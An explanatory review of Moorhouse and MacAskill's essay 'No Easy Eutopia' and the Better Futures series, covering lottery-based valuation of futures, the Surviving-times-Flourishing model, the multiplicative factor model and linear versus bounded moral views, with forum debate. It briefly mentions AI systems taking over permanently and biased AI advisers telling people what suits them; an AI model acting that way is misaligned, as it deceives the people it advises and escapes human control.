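# No Easy Eutopia: Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument that near-best futures are a narrow target

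## What the essay asks and how it measures the value of a future

*No Easy Eutopia* is an essay in moral philosophy by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society handles the arrival of very advanced AI, which published the essay in August 2025. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the long-run future, supposing that humanity avoids extinction and comparable disasters. They argue that even then only a narrow range of futures would come close to the best possible, and that many futures people today would call utopian would miss most of the achievable value. Thomas More formed "utopia" from the Greek words for "no place". "Eutopia" uses the Greek root for "good" instead, and means a very good future that need not be perfect or unattainable.

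The essay is the second of five in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025). *Introducing Better Futures* gives the short case for improving the futures in which humanity survives, as well as making survival more likely. *No Easy Eutopia* asks how large a target the best futures are. *Convergence and Compromise*, also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, asks whether people would steer towards the best futures even if that target is small. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that present actions can have lasting effects in ways other than preventing catastrophe, and *How to Make the Future Better* lists things to do. A supplement by MacAskill and Phil Trammell sets out the underlying model formally.

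### The question and the island

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures with a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia*, or *near-best future*, has at least 90% of its value, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%. "No easy eutopia" is the view that only a small fraction of the futures humanity could reach if it survives are mostly great. The fraction weights each future by its probability, assuming that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. The 50% threshold is chosen for convenience and has no moral significance of its own.

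The assumption about effort separates the question of how narrow the target is from the question of whether society would steer toward it. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with an expedition to an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, if the ship's navigation works and points at the island, or if the crew can send out small boats so that not everyone has to land. *No Easy Eutopia* is about the size of the island. The third essay covers navigation, which stands for a society that converges on the right moral view and acts on it, and the small boats, which stand for a minority with the right view who bargain with everyone else. Even a proof that near-best futures are a very narrow target would therefore leave open whether society reaches one.

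The Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, featured the series for a week from 20 April 2026, as Tremlett announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026). Moorhouse answered readers in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, where one reader preferred to think of society as the ship itself, drifting through better and worse waters. Moorhouse agreed that the island image can confuse people. It suggests a sharp border between success and failure, and it leaves out how well things go on board.

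### Measuring a future by gambles

What would it mean for one future to be 60% as good as another? Moorhouse and MacAskill answer with lotteries. They give extinction the value 0, where extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They give a best feasible future the value 1. For any future $F$ in between, find the probability $p$ at which $F$ is exactly as good as a lottery that yields a best feasible future $B$ with probability $p$ and extinction $E$ otherwise:

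$$v(F) = p \quad \text{exactly when} \quad F \sim \big(p\,B,\ (1-p)\,E\big)$$

A future worth 0.3 is one that a 30% chance of the best would match. Futures worse than extinction come out negative.

The method only works for moral views whose ranking of prospects meets the four conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result in the theory of rational choice. The ranking must be complete, meaning that of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. It must be transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Continuity requires that when A, B and C are ranked this way, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order. A ranking that meets all four conditions has a numerical value function, which is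 unique once someone picks a zero and a unit, like a temperature scale.

Some serious views fail these tests. A person who thinks that certain outcomes are incomparable rejects completeness, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "a very substantive assumption". They leave to later work how much widespread incomparability would change the argument. Someone who holds that no amount of happiness could make up for even a tiny chance of one life of torture rejects continuity. Someone who denies that outcomes are good or bad impartially, as opposed to good or bad for someone, has no impartial value to measure. Non-consequentialists can still accept the framework, because ranking outcomes does not commit anyone to the claim that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. The argument does not need objective moral facts either, since a sceptic can read "correct" as "what I would value after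 ideal reflection".

The 99.99th percentile also depends on whose probabilities are used. If they were the reader's own, no reader could change their mind about how good the best feasible future is. And if the benchmark moved with the odds, an improvement to every possible future would raise the benchmark too. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore use the probabilities of an observer who is far better informed than anyone now alive but still doesn't know how chaotic processes will turn out.

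On this scale, a move from 10% to 20% is worth as much as a move from 90% to 100%. A future's rating already reflects any caution about risk, so someone who prefers a safe, decent future to a coin flip between the best future and extinction has rated the decent future above 50%. A low rating is therefore a much stronger claim than it sounds, because someone who rates a future at 10% would give it up for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction.

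### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science keeps advancing without endangering the world, the natural environment has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Most people would surely place this world near the top of any scale.

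If a future of a hundred billion happy people falls short of mostly great, its value is below 0.5. A eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The gamble is therefore better than a guarantee of the happy future. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that, because of this implication, their thesis is not intuitively obvious. They add that one may *hope* for the gamble and still think it wrong to *choose* it, for instance because it is wrong to take enormous risks on other people's behalf.

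A second worry, about tone, is that a reader who learns that some future has a tiny fraction of the possible value may picture it as barren. In the April 2026 discussion thread, Moorhouse called this a "missing mood" in how the series presents its ideas. The present world, even with all its pain removed, may have only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future, and a common-sense utopia could be wildly better than today while still scoring close to zero. All its joy, freedom and discovery would be real. Moorhouse is right that a fraction doesn't measure absolute value, but this doesn't change the ranking. If a wonderful world scores one in a thousand, then by definition a 1% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is ten times better than having that world for certain.

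### Surviving times Flourishing

The fraction matters to the series because of a simple model of where there is most to gain. In Forethought's supplement, *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill and Trammell write the expected value of the future as the chance of survival times the expected value given survival, plus the chance of non-survival times the expected value given non-survival. They define *Surviving* so that the second term is close to zero. Humanity Survives if nothing happens by 2100 that essentially guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. Extinction counts as failure, and so does a permanent takeover by AI systems whose goals produce nothing of value. They include the 0.1-point margin because a takeover would rarely leave a future worth *exactly* zero. Under a stricter definition, most current work to prevent takeover would count as improving the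 future rather than raising the chance of Surviving.

What remains is

$$\text{value of the future} \approx S \times F$$

where $S$ is the probability of Surviving and $F$, *Flourishing*, is the expected value of the future if humanity Survives. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched the series, illustrates the model with $S$ = 0.8 and $F$ = 0.1. The future is then worth 0.08. Perfect survival would raise that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Perfect flourishing at the same risk of catastrophe would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Lifting Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as abolishing the risk entirely.

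The ratio of the two gains is $S(1-F)/F(1-S)$. The series gives these cases:

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

Flourishing is a much larger problem than survival only if the figure for Flourishing is low. If survival stays at 80% and a surviving humanity could expect 80% of the best feasible value, the two problems are equally large. If it could expect 90%, survival is the larger problem by more than two to one. This is why the series needs *No Easy Eutopia*. If almost no future reaches the mostly-great line, as the essay argues, Flourishing cannot be much above 50%, and at 80% survival it is about 4 times as large a problem as survival. For that ratio to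 rise from 4 to 36, typical futures must fall far below the line, and people must also fail to steer towards the best ones.

Whether a large problem is worth working on also depends on how neglected it is and how hard it is to make progress on. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two factors roughly cancel. They conclude that both kinds of work deserve a significant share of effort, and they expect that if their case is wrong, it is wrong about tractability. They argue that Flourishing is more neglected because people already want very much to stay alive. By official valuations of a life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all by 0.1 percentage points, whereas hardly anyone will pay to prevent subtle moral mistakes thousands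 of years from now. Rohin Shah, commenting under MacAskill's post, doubted that the desire to live protects people much, because they spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing, which kills nearly everybody.

### Objections from the side of survival

The comparison reverses if catastrophe is likely enough. MacAskill said at the launch that the argument "doesn't go through" for readers with a very high "p(doom)", meaning their estimated probability of such a catastrophe. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, someone who works full-time on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) objected that humanity's chance of survival is far from its maximum. MacAskill had cited forecasts of about 1% and 4% for extinction this century, and the philosopher Toby Ord's 16% for existential risk of all kinds. The critic thought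 any figure under 10% was untenable for AI alone, since people grow more pessimistic the longer they study the problem. Others replied that the people who go into the field are those who were already worried.

Much of this dispute came from the word "ceiling". MacAskill had meant only that survival is closer to its maximum than flourishing is to its own. After he clarified this, the critic found the argument "fascinating" and was willing to lean a little towards flourishing. Under the formula, survival becomes the larger problem when $S$ drops below $F$. If Flourishing is 0.1, the risk of doom would have to exceed 90%, and even odds of doom still leave a ratio of 9. If Flourishing is 0.5, survival becomes the larger problem once doom is more likely than not. So to judge which problem is larger, a pessimist about AI also needs a view on how good surviving futures would be.

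Another commenter objected that getting through one century is not enough without *existential security*, a lasting reduction of the risk to a very low level, which is much harder to achieve. MacAskill replied that later risk reduces the value of Surviving and of Flourishing by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This is correct only if nobody can affect the later risk, as the supplement assumes for simplicity. He added that ways of reducing it, such as wiser collective decisions, look more like work on Flourishing, and that a civilisation that survives the next century will probably last very long anyway. One participant replied that space settlement could reduce the risk without anybody becoming wiser. If each of $n$ independent settlements has a probability $p$ of dying out in some period, the chance that all of them do is $p^n$, which falls quickly as $n$ grows.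 The example suggests a third factor, long-run security, that the model holds fixed. Under the model, it would offer more room for improvement than Flourishing only if its present level were even lower than that of Flourishing.

The model also assumes that $F$ is positive. A commenter named JackM pointed out that survival might be bad, because wild animals may live mostly miserable lives that nobody ever improves, and people may create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer. Preventing extinction would then make things worse, whereas promoting flourishing is good either way. MacAskill agreed with the core of this point and said it was part of the motive for the series, but he expected wild animals to be a tiny share of any future population. The sun puts out about two billion times the energy that reaches Earth, and digital beings could use far more of it than animals can. Ben West's reply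 posed more of a problem for the series, because he argued that particular attempts to promote flourishing are seldom robust. For example, giving digital beings rights might protect them but also leave humans vastly outnumbered. Preventing extinction, on the other hand, often looks like one of the most robust things anyone can do. Moorhouse later explained that the series leaves out net-negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that neither author thinks they are negligible.

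### Which worlds get saved

MacAskill and Trammell argue that work on survival is less valuable than it seems, because a world that needed rescuing is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing is then 10%. If someone learns that their work averted a catastrophe, the probability that they live in the badly run world rises to 0.38/(0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. Expected Flourishing falls to 1.9%, so the rescue was worth about a fifth of what it would be worth at average Flourishing.

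The numbers are invented, and the direction of the effect depends on what makes a world dangerous. A critic in the same comments suggested that competition between companies and between countries drives the risk from AI, and that it has also driven much of human progress. If so, the worlds saved at the margin might be rather good. MacAskill agreed about the history but thought it an unclear guide to a world with advanced AI, and he was torn about whether centralised or decentralised power would lead to a better future.

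Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who discloses now working for Forethought, later defended the series in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, published in February. The post puts the odds of a near-best future at about one in ten and the number of people working specifically to raise them at around ten. Its model assumes a 10% risk of extinction and a 10% chance of a near-best future given survival, with all other surviving futures 1% as good as a near-best one. Flourishing, the expected value of the future given survival, is then 0.109 on a scale where a near-best future is 1, and the shortfall in flourishing is about 74 times as large a problem as extinction risk. The post equates the whole extinction risk with a 1.9% drop in the odds of a near-best future, but its inputs give about 1.2 percentage points, which slightly strengthens its case.

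But the one in ten is a judgement, and the 1% is an assumption. The judgement is based on the historical record, in which no society has come near the best it could have been, most societies kept slaves, and the present one mistreats hundreds of billions of animals. That record is decent evidence that societies that don't aim at the best miss it. It is weaker evidence about how far short a rich and free society would fall, and the ratio depends on that distance.

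## How a single moral error could cost most of the value

*No Easy Eutopia* first argues that even a rich and free society could fall far short of the ideal. Since the rise of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments or rigid hereditary ranks. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these practices came from prevailing moral beliefs, not a lack of resources, and that often even the victims did not recognise them as wrong. They think the present is a moral catastrophe too, a term they take from the philosopher Evan Williams but use for a large loss of value whether or not anyone is to blame. Their leading example is animal farming. Tens of billions of animals a year live in misery, and their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

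Readers who care little about animals can reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. Someone who is pro-life objects to the more than 70 million abortions carried out each year, over 100 times the number of homicides. A cosmopolitan, who gives people's interests the same weight wherever they live, objects to millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases and to immigration rules that keep the world poor. A conservative objects to sex before marriage, gambling and falling birth rates. These three would agree on few reforms, but each should think that the world has lost a significant fraction of the value it could have had. None of them has to think that the world is worse than extinction or getting worse.

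A very rich society might solve some of these problems without trying. Money and medicine would save the children, but they wouldn't fix the problems the conservative sees, and the conservative may expect technology to make things worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the hopeful view with a patient who has chronic pain but an otherwise good life. The patient's life is far from ideal, but one cure would bring it close. If the world is like that patient, its present failures are weak evidence of how hard a great future is to reach. The argument therefore depends on moral errors that would persist even in a very rich society.

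### Four ways for a happy world to fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill look for such errors in common-sense utopia, their free and happy society of a hundred billion people. One possible error is that it is too small. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could hold billions of times as much value as a single solar system. But a larger society wouldn't make the people already alive any better off, so few of them would ask for one and none would feel deprived without it.

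Philosophers also disagree about how to value populations of different sizes. On the *total view*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and lives below that level count against the total. Suppose the same resources could support either a trillion lives with a wellbeing of 10 or ten billion lives with a wellbeing of 100. On the total view, the large population is worth ten times as much, so choosing the small one loses 90% of the value. With a critical level of 15, the large population is worth minus 5 trillion and the small one 850 billion. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) add that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of a set of axioms that each seem obvious,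 which philosophers have proved in several "impossibility theorems".

Digital beings, conscious minds that run on computers, could eventually outnumber biological ones by far. If humans own them as they own software today, the beings may suffer or live much worse lives than they could have. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoy their work, and if switching them off is a kind of death, there would be an enormous number of deaths. Giving them full rights, including the vote, is also risky. Their population can grow quickly, so they would soon form a large majority and control how society is run. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important could see that as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile. A society could make the wrong choice through mistaken beliefs or indifference, or because biased AI advisers told people what suited them.

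Theories of wellbeing are a third source of error. Hedonists hold that only the quality of conscious experience makes a life go well. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, while preference theorists think wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Today these theories mostly have the same practical implications, because money, health and education improve lives on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to different curves drawn through the same few points, which can diverge widely beyond the range of those points. A civilisation that can design new kinds of minds would be far outside that range. It might fill the future with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no autonomy or growth. On an objective-list theory, that future would lack almost everything of value. If the hedonists are right, a civilisation of scholars, artists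 and friends would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

The fourth case is the division of space. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the early waves of settlement to capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available, partly because a settled star system may be easier to defend than to seize. If whoever arrives first may keep what they find, a handful of people could end up with almost everything. Dividing resources equally would give many of them to people who have no use for them or would use them for harm. Some environmentalists and some people who prioritize reducing suffering would object to any settlement, and would rather keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would consider that reserve a catastrophe.

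The essay lists many shorter examples, including a ban on the most valuable experiences and a world of near-identical lives. One concerns discounting, the practice of giving later years less weight. Suppose that decision-makers in 2100 discount each successive year by 2%. They could accept a policy that makes the next year better by one unit and every year from 2300 worse by half a unit, for a million years. By their accounting the loss is about 0.4 units, and without discounting it is about 500,000. (In the essay's own version the losses start in 2250. At 2% that is slightly too early, since the discounted loss would be about 1.2 units and the policy would be rejected, but a delay of a decade or so repairs the example.)

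Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that on many of these issues there is "no safe option", because whatever society does will be a disaster according to some reasonable moral view. Being cautious does not remove the risk. A society that keeps its early twenty-first-century values may miss centuries of moral progress, one that lets its values drift may end up with worthless ones, and one that constantly polices itself for moral error may become oppressive.

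Disagreement between moral views doesn't by itself make the target narrow, because a society might happen to choose the correct view's answer on every issue. The target is narrow only if there are many such issues, if society is unreliable at choosing the right answers, and if a wrong answer on just one loses most of the value. The essay assumes that nobody makes a serious effort to find the best answers, which makes the second condition plausible. The other two depend on how the issues combine.

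The idea that one missing element could ruin an otherwise excellent future is older than *No Easy Eutopia*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, published *Value Is Fragile* on 29 January 2009 (*[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*). He imagined a mind with almost all human values except the dislike of repetition, which might replay its best experience forever. He thought there was more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, though not that this was true of every value. Yudkowsky worried about a future in which humans had failed to pass on their goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill extend the worry to futures that humans run themselves and in which they get most of what they want.

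### The value of the future as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill propose a model to show how one flaw could remove most of the future's value. In the model, that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. Without the third factor, the product would be 0.71.

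In the general version there are $N$ independent factors, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

$$V = X_1 \times X_2 \times \cdots \times X_N, \qquad E[V] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^N$$

The average score stays at one half however many factors there are, but the expected value of the future halves with each added factor. With five factors, the expected value is 1/32, or about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034.

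The share of futures that are mostly great depends on the value of a best feasible future. The essay defines a best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64, but here it uses the 99.9th, which is 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't work out the share of mostly-great futures, but it follows from the model. About 1.6% of futures reach half of the lower benchmark and about 0.6% reach half of the higher one, so the target is narrow in both cases.

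The result is much more sensitive to the model's other assumptions. The table gives further calculations for five factors, all using the 99.99th percentile as the benchmark.

| Version of the model | Average future, as a share of a best feasible one | Mostly-great futures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, evenly spread, multiplied | 5% | 0.6% |
| Perfectly correlated | 17% | 13% |
| Averaged instead of multiplied | 55% | 62% |
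| Usually high (mean score 0.9), independent, multiplied | 62% | 80% |

Full independence is unlikely, because a society that reasons well about digital beings will probably also reason well about wellbeing, and a careless one may get both wrong. But even with perfect correlation, 87% of futures fall below the line, so the argument doesn't require independence.

The pessimistic conclusion depends on the even spread of scores. In the model, a score below 0.1 is exactly as likely as one above 0.9, and the essay offers no evidence for that. If societies usually do well on each issue, with an average score of 0.9, four futures in five are mostly great. Someone who expects high scores can still reach a pessimistic conclusion by adding factors, since with twenty of them the expected product falls to 0.12. But the number of factors depends partly on how the issues are divided. "The treatment of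 digital beings" could be one factor, or three if ownership, death and voting rights are counted separately. If each of the three has an even spread, the split lowers the expected value of the future fourfold, although nothing about the future has changed.

Multiplication is well founded in some cases. A total utilitarian judges an outcome by its total wellbeing, which is the number of beings times their average wellbeing. On that view, a huge population of the wrong kind of being is worth almost nothing. The case for multiplying is weaker elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a person whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression may have wellbeing closer to that of an ordinary life than to the best lives. That is a heavy loss, but an ordinary life is worth much more than nothing. A world of happy, free and nearly identical people might likewise lose a third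 of its value, rather than 97%, because it lacks diversity. If the worst possible score on most issues is well above zero, a future must fail on several issues to fall below the mostly-great line.

At 80% survival, the shortfall in Flourishing is about 78 times as large a problem as the risk of not Surviving in the first version in the table, and about 2.4 times as large in the version with high scores. The model shows how a future could be excellent in most respects and still lose nearly all its value, but it doesn't show whether the real future is like that. The four cases matter more than the arithmetic for answering that question. Population size gives the argument its firmest support, at least for those who think value grows with the number of good lives.

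### Why a great future can look close

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the *hedonic treadmill* to explain why near-best futures seem within reach even if they are rare. The term describes people's tendency to return to their usual level of satisfaction after a gain. Someone thinks that life would be almost perfect with a better job, gets the job, and soon finds that other things are missing. People may make the same mistake about society. A world without poverty and war looks near-best to us, but its inhabitants would adjust and see a great deal left to improve. If this kept happening, they would have to conclude that the best futures had been much further away than they first thought.

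This is weak evidence. People on the hedonic treadmill do change their minds, but their later judgement isn't necessarily correct. They may have been right that the job would give them most of what they needed, and then stopped noticing what it gave them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that the analogy could mislead readers into thinking that people will always notice what is missing. The errors they worry about most would leave everyone content. Hardly anyone thinks that a happy society is worse for being small. Future people might also engineer their own preferences, or their children's, so that they are delighted with circumstances that are mediocre compared with what was possible.

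### What extreme fragility would imply

In the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the argument proves too much. If the value of the future is the product of a great many factors, people who fix one of them will still get most of the others wrong. Making the future ten times better might only move it from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-9}$ of the best possible. Shulman argued that far more is at stake in worlds where value is not fragile, because better knowledge, bargaining and wealth lead people to get most things right. He would therefore put more effort into protecting such worlds from disruption, for instance by a permanent dictator with strange ideas.

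MacAskill replied that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors but may not be if there are five, so the best opportunities may lie where value is a product of only a few things. He added that people could focus on worlds where society has already got all but one factor right. If five factors average 1/2 each, perfecting one raises the expected value from 1/32 to 1/16. If four are already perfect, perfecting the fifth raises it from 1/2 to 1, a gain sixteen times as large.

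He also accepted Shulman's point about worlds where people converge on good values, and said the series makes a similar argument. He did not accept it for worlds where the future is robust only because the correct moral theory is easy to satisfy, since applying it there requires comparing the stakes across theories.

Moorhouse replied that if all five factors rise and fall together, the expected value of the future is 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though no factor has improved on average. Work that makes a society good at everything at once could therefore be very valuable, and it might look much like the protection Shulman recommends. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill infers that one decision-maker who settled every major question could be better in expectation than many separate ones, even if that person did somewhat worse on each question. He finds this idea intriguing, but the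 record of centralised power is terrible, and he wants much more investigation before anyone acts on the argument. Because the factors multiply, improvements also do more good when spread across them. Raising all five averages from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a product of 0.078, while raising just one from 0.5 to 1 gives 0.063.

James Brobin, a reader who questioned Moorhouse on the forum in April 2026, came to the opposite conclusion to Shulman. If there are hundreds of factors, an average future might have $10^{-20}$ of the value of a near-best one. Brobin argued that work on flourishing would then probably matter more than work on survival, even if progress on flourishing were extremely hard. The model offers some support for this, because perfecting one factor doubles the expected value however many others there are, whereas removing a 20% risk of catastrophe raises it by only a quarter.

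But this holds only for someone who is sure of the model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that value is the product of a hundred factors, and a 10% chance that a surviving humanity reliably gets 80% of the best feasible value. Doubling the value of futures in the first case adds about $10^{-30}$ to expected value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.0008. So the hundred-factor model gives people little reason to work on flourishing unless they are nearly certain of it, and the case for that work is stronger with a handful of factors than with hundreds.

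### Futures worse than extinction

Brobin also objects that the model leaves out bad futures. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative, but humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe, ignore the interests of digital beings or punish wrongdoers without limit, which might be worse than extinction. In that case, efforts to increase humanity's power could do harm. Letting scores go negative wouldn't easily fix the model, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. The model also implies that a larger civilisation is always better if the other factors stay the same, but a larger civilisation is worse if the average life is bad.

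In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Brobin suggested that the future should be neutral in expectation, because self-modification and evolutionary pressure would make future people very different from us. Moorhouse replied that the series had left out negative futures only to keep its focus. He also saw a deep disagreement about the change in values, between people who think a great future must carry on recognisably human values and people who think it must depart from them radically. Only the first group has reason to treat the change itself as a loss.

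MacAskill has also explained why he focuses on the upside. In draft work on moral uncertainty, he estimates that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of comparable goods. He expects people to create bads less often than they pass up chances to create goods, and he thinks the risk of astronomical suffering is hard to reduce. He is "far from certain" of the conclusion. Including negative futures would not widen the target, since none is mostly great, but it would lower the expected value of survival.

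## Which moral views make a great future easy to reach

Even if moral errors are common, most of them could make the future only slightly worse on some moral views. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore give a second argument, which sorts moral views by their structure. On an *easygoing* view, a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best feasible one. On a *fussy* view, mostly-great futures are very unlikely (say, under 1%) unless people deliberately aim at the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that nearly every plausible view is fussy.

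Moorhouse and MacAskill first distinguish moral views by how the maximum value a civilisation could attain grows with the resources it controls. On a *linear* view, twice the resources allow twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. On a *bounded* view, value cannot exceed some fixed limit, so extra resources add less and less. They set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because these would justify a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. They also set aside views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, which they consider less plausible and fussier than bounded views.

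### Linear views

Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming nobody else put the other galaxies to excellent use. Common-sense utopia, which occupies one star system out of roughly $10^{22}$, would achieve a far smaller fraction.

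On a linear view, even a large future must use its resources efficiently to be mostly great. Each parcel of resources adds to the total independently, so some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit, and the best outcome repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A future's score is the share of resources it uses multiplied by its efficiency relative to the best arrangement. A civilisation that used 90% of all resources at half the best efficiency would score 0.45, which is below the threshold for a mostly-great future.

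How hard that line is to reach depends on how much the likely uses of resources differ in value. If most of them came within 20% of the best, any civilisation that settled the reachable universe would do well. Moorhouse and MacAskill instead think value per unit of resources is *fat-tailed*, meaning a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. They note that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations follow fat-tailed distributions, and that the good health programmes do per dollar seems to follow one too. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating.

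Their only data on experiences come from a pilot survey. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, asked people on an online work platform about the most intense and second most intense pleasures and pains they could remember. Of 110 responses, 97 looked genuine. For both pleasure and pain, the median respondent rated the top experience twice as intense as the second. If intensity halved with each further step down the ranking, an experience a hundredth as intense as the strongest would be six or seven steps below it. Simulated answers also matched the real ones better when the simulation drew experiences from a heavy-tailed distribution than from a normal one.

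The same respondents also rated their experiences from 0 to 10, and the median scores for the top two pleasures were 9.6 and 8.5, a ratio of only about 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people squeeze extreme experiences into the top of the scale. But people may equally exaggerate when asked for a multiple, and the two researchers recommend treating the answers as rough intuitions with considerable measurement error. Even accurate answers would concern the intensity of human experiences, not the value that a unit of resources can produce. The analogies are weak too. Cities and fortunes grow through compounding gains, and value need not arise that way. Health programmes do differ enormously, but a funder who compares them can choose one of the best.

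Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if value per unit *might* be fat-tailed, its expected distribution is fat-tailed too. This is correct, so the expected gain from finding the best uses could be large. But it doesn't show that mostly-great futures are unlikely, because Moorhouse and MacAskill set their benchmark by the probabilities of a very well-informed observer, who would presumably know whether the best uses are far better than ordinary ones. Their better reason is that an advanced civilisation could build an enormous range of things, most of which would have little or no value. On a linear view, scale alone prevents any future that stays within one galaxy from being mostly great. For civilisations that spread much further, whether mostly-great futures are unlikely depends on the conjecture that the best uses are far better than ordinary ones, which is plausible but has little direct evidence.

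Even on a linear view, additional resources might also achieve less and less in practice. A utilitarian might use resources to look for ways of creating infinite value, or to cooperate with distant civilisations they could never contact but whose choices they could predict. The utilitarian would try the most promising options first, leaving less promising ones for later resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the future would still have to be optimised for something very specific and unusual.

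### A limit on the value of the universe

Linear views have a well-known problem called *fanaticism*, where a tiny chance of a valuable enough outcome outweighs a guarantee of a wonderful one. If common-sense utopia has $10^{-22}$ of the best feasible value, then on a linear view a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is about $10^{17}$ times as good as common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this ranking seems wrong, even for someone who would never take the gamble.

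This is one motive for putting a limit on value. The most natural limit applies to the universe as a whole, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it changes little. The universe is probably huge and full of other civilisations, so humanity can make only a tiny difference to its total value, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. A simple function shows the effect:

$$v(x) = \frac{x}{1+x}$$

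In this illustrative function, $x$ is the number of star systems as good as common-sense utopia, and value approaches 1 as $x$ grows. If other civilisations already fill $10^{30}$ systems, then using half of humanity's $10^{22}$ systems yields half of the attainable gain, to within one part in a hundred million. The view is practically linear, so it is fussy.

But this result depends on knowing that the other flourishing systems exist. In an otherwise empty universe, humanity could add almost 1 on this function, and common-sense utopia alone would add 0.5. With $10^{30}$ systems already flourishing, everything humanity could do would add about $10^{-38}$. For someone who thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that humanity is alone, that case dominates the expected value, and in it common-sense utopia is half as good as the best future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues in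 *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) that the size of the universe has an extremely heavy-tailed probability distribution, and that total welfare beyond our influence very probably does too. This makes a large amount of such welfare likely but doesn't rule out there being none. So a universe-wide limit can be easygoing for people who don't know whether the universe is full, even though it is fussy for an observer who knows that it is.

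### A limit on the difference humanity makes

The other option is a *difference-making* view, which applies the limit to the value humanity adds to the universe, whatever exists elsewhere. If the limit is too high for humanity to get near, the view is again roughly linear. If it is low enough for common-sense utopia to be a mostly-great future, scale no longer matters much, and wasting some resources matters little as long as enough others go to something good.

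What matters then is how the view combines goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. *Separate aggregation* applies the bounded function to the goods and to the bads, and then subtracts one result from the other. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the function once. With $g$ for goods and $b$ for bads, and with bads treated as the mirror image of goods:

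$$V_{\text{separate}} = v(g) - v(b), \qquad V_{\text{joint}} = v(g-b)$$

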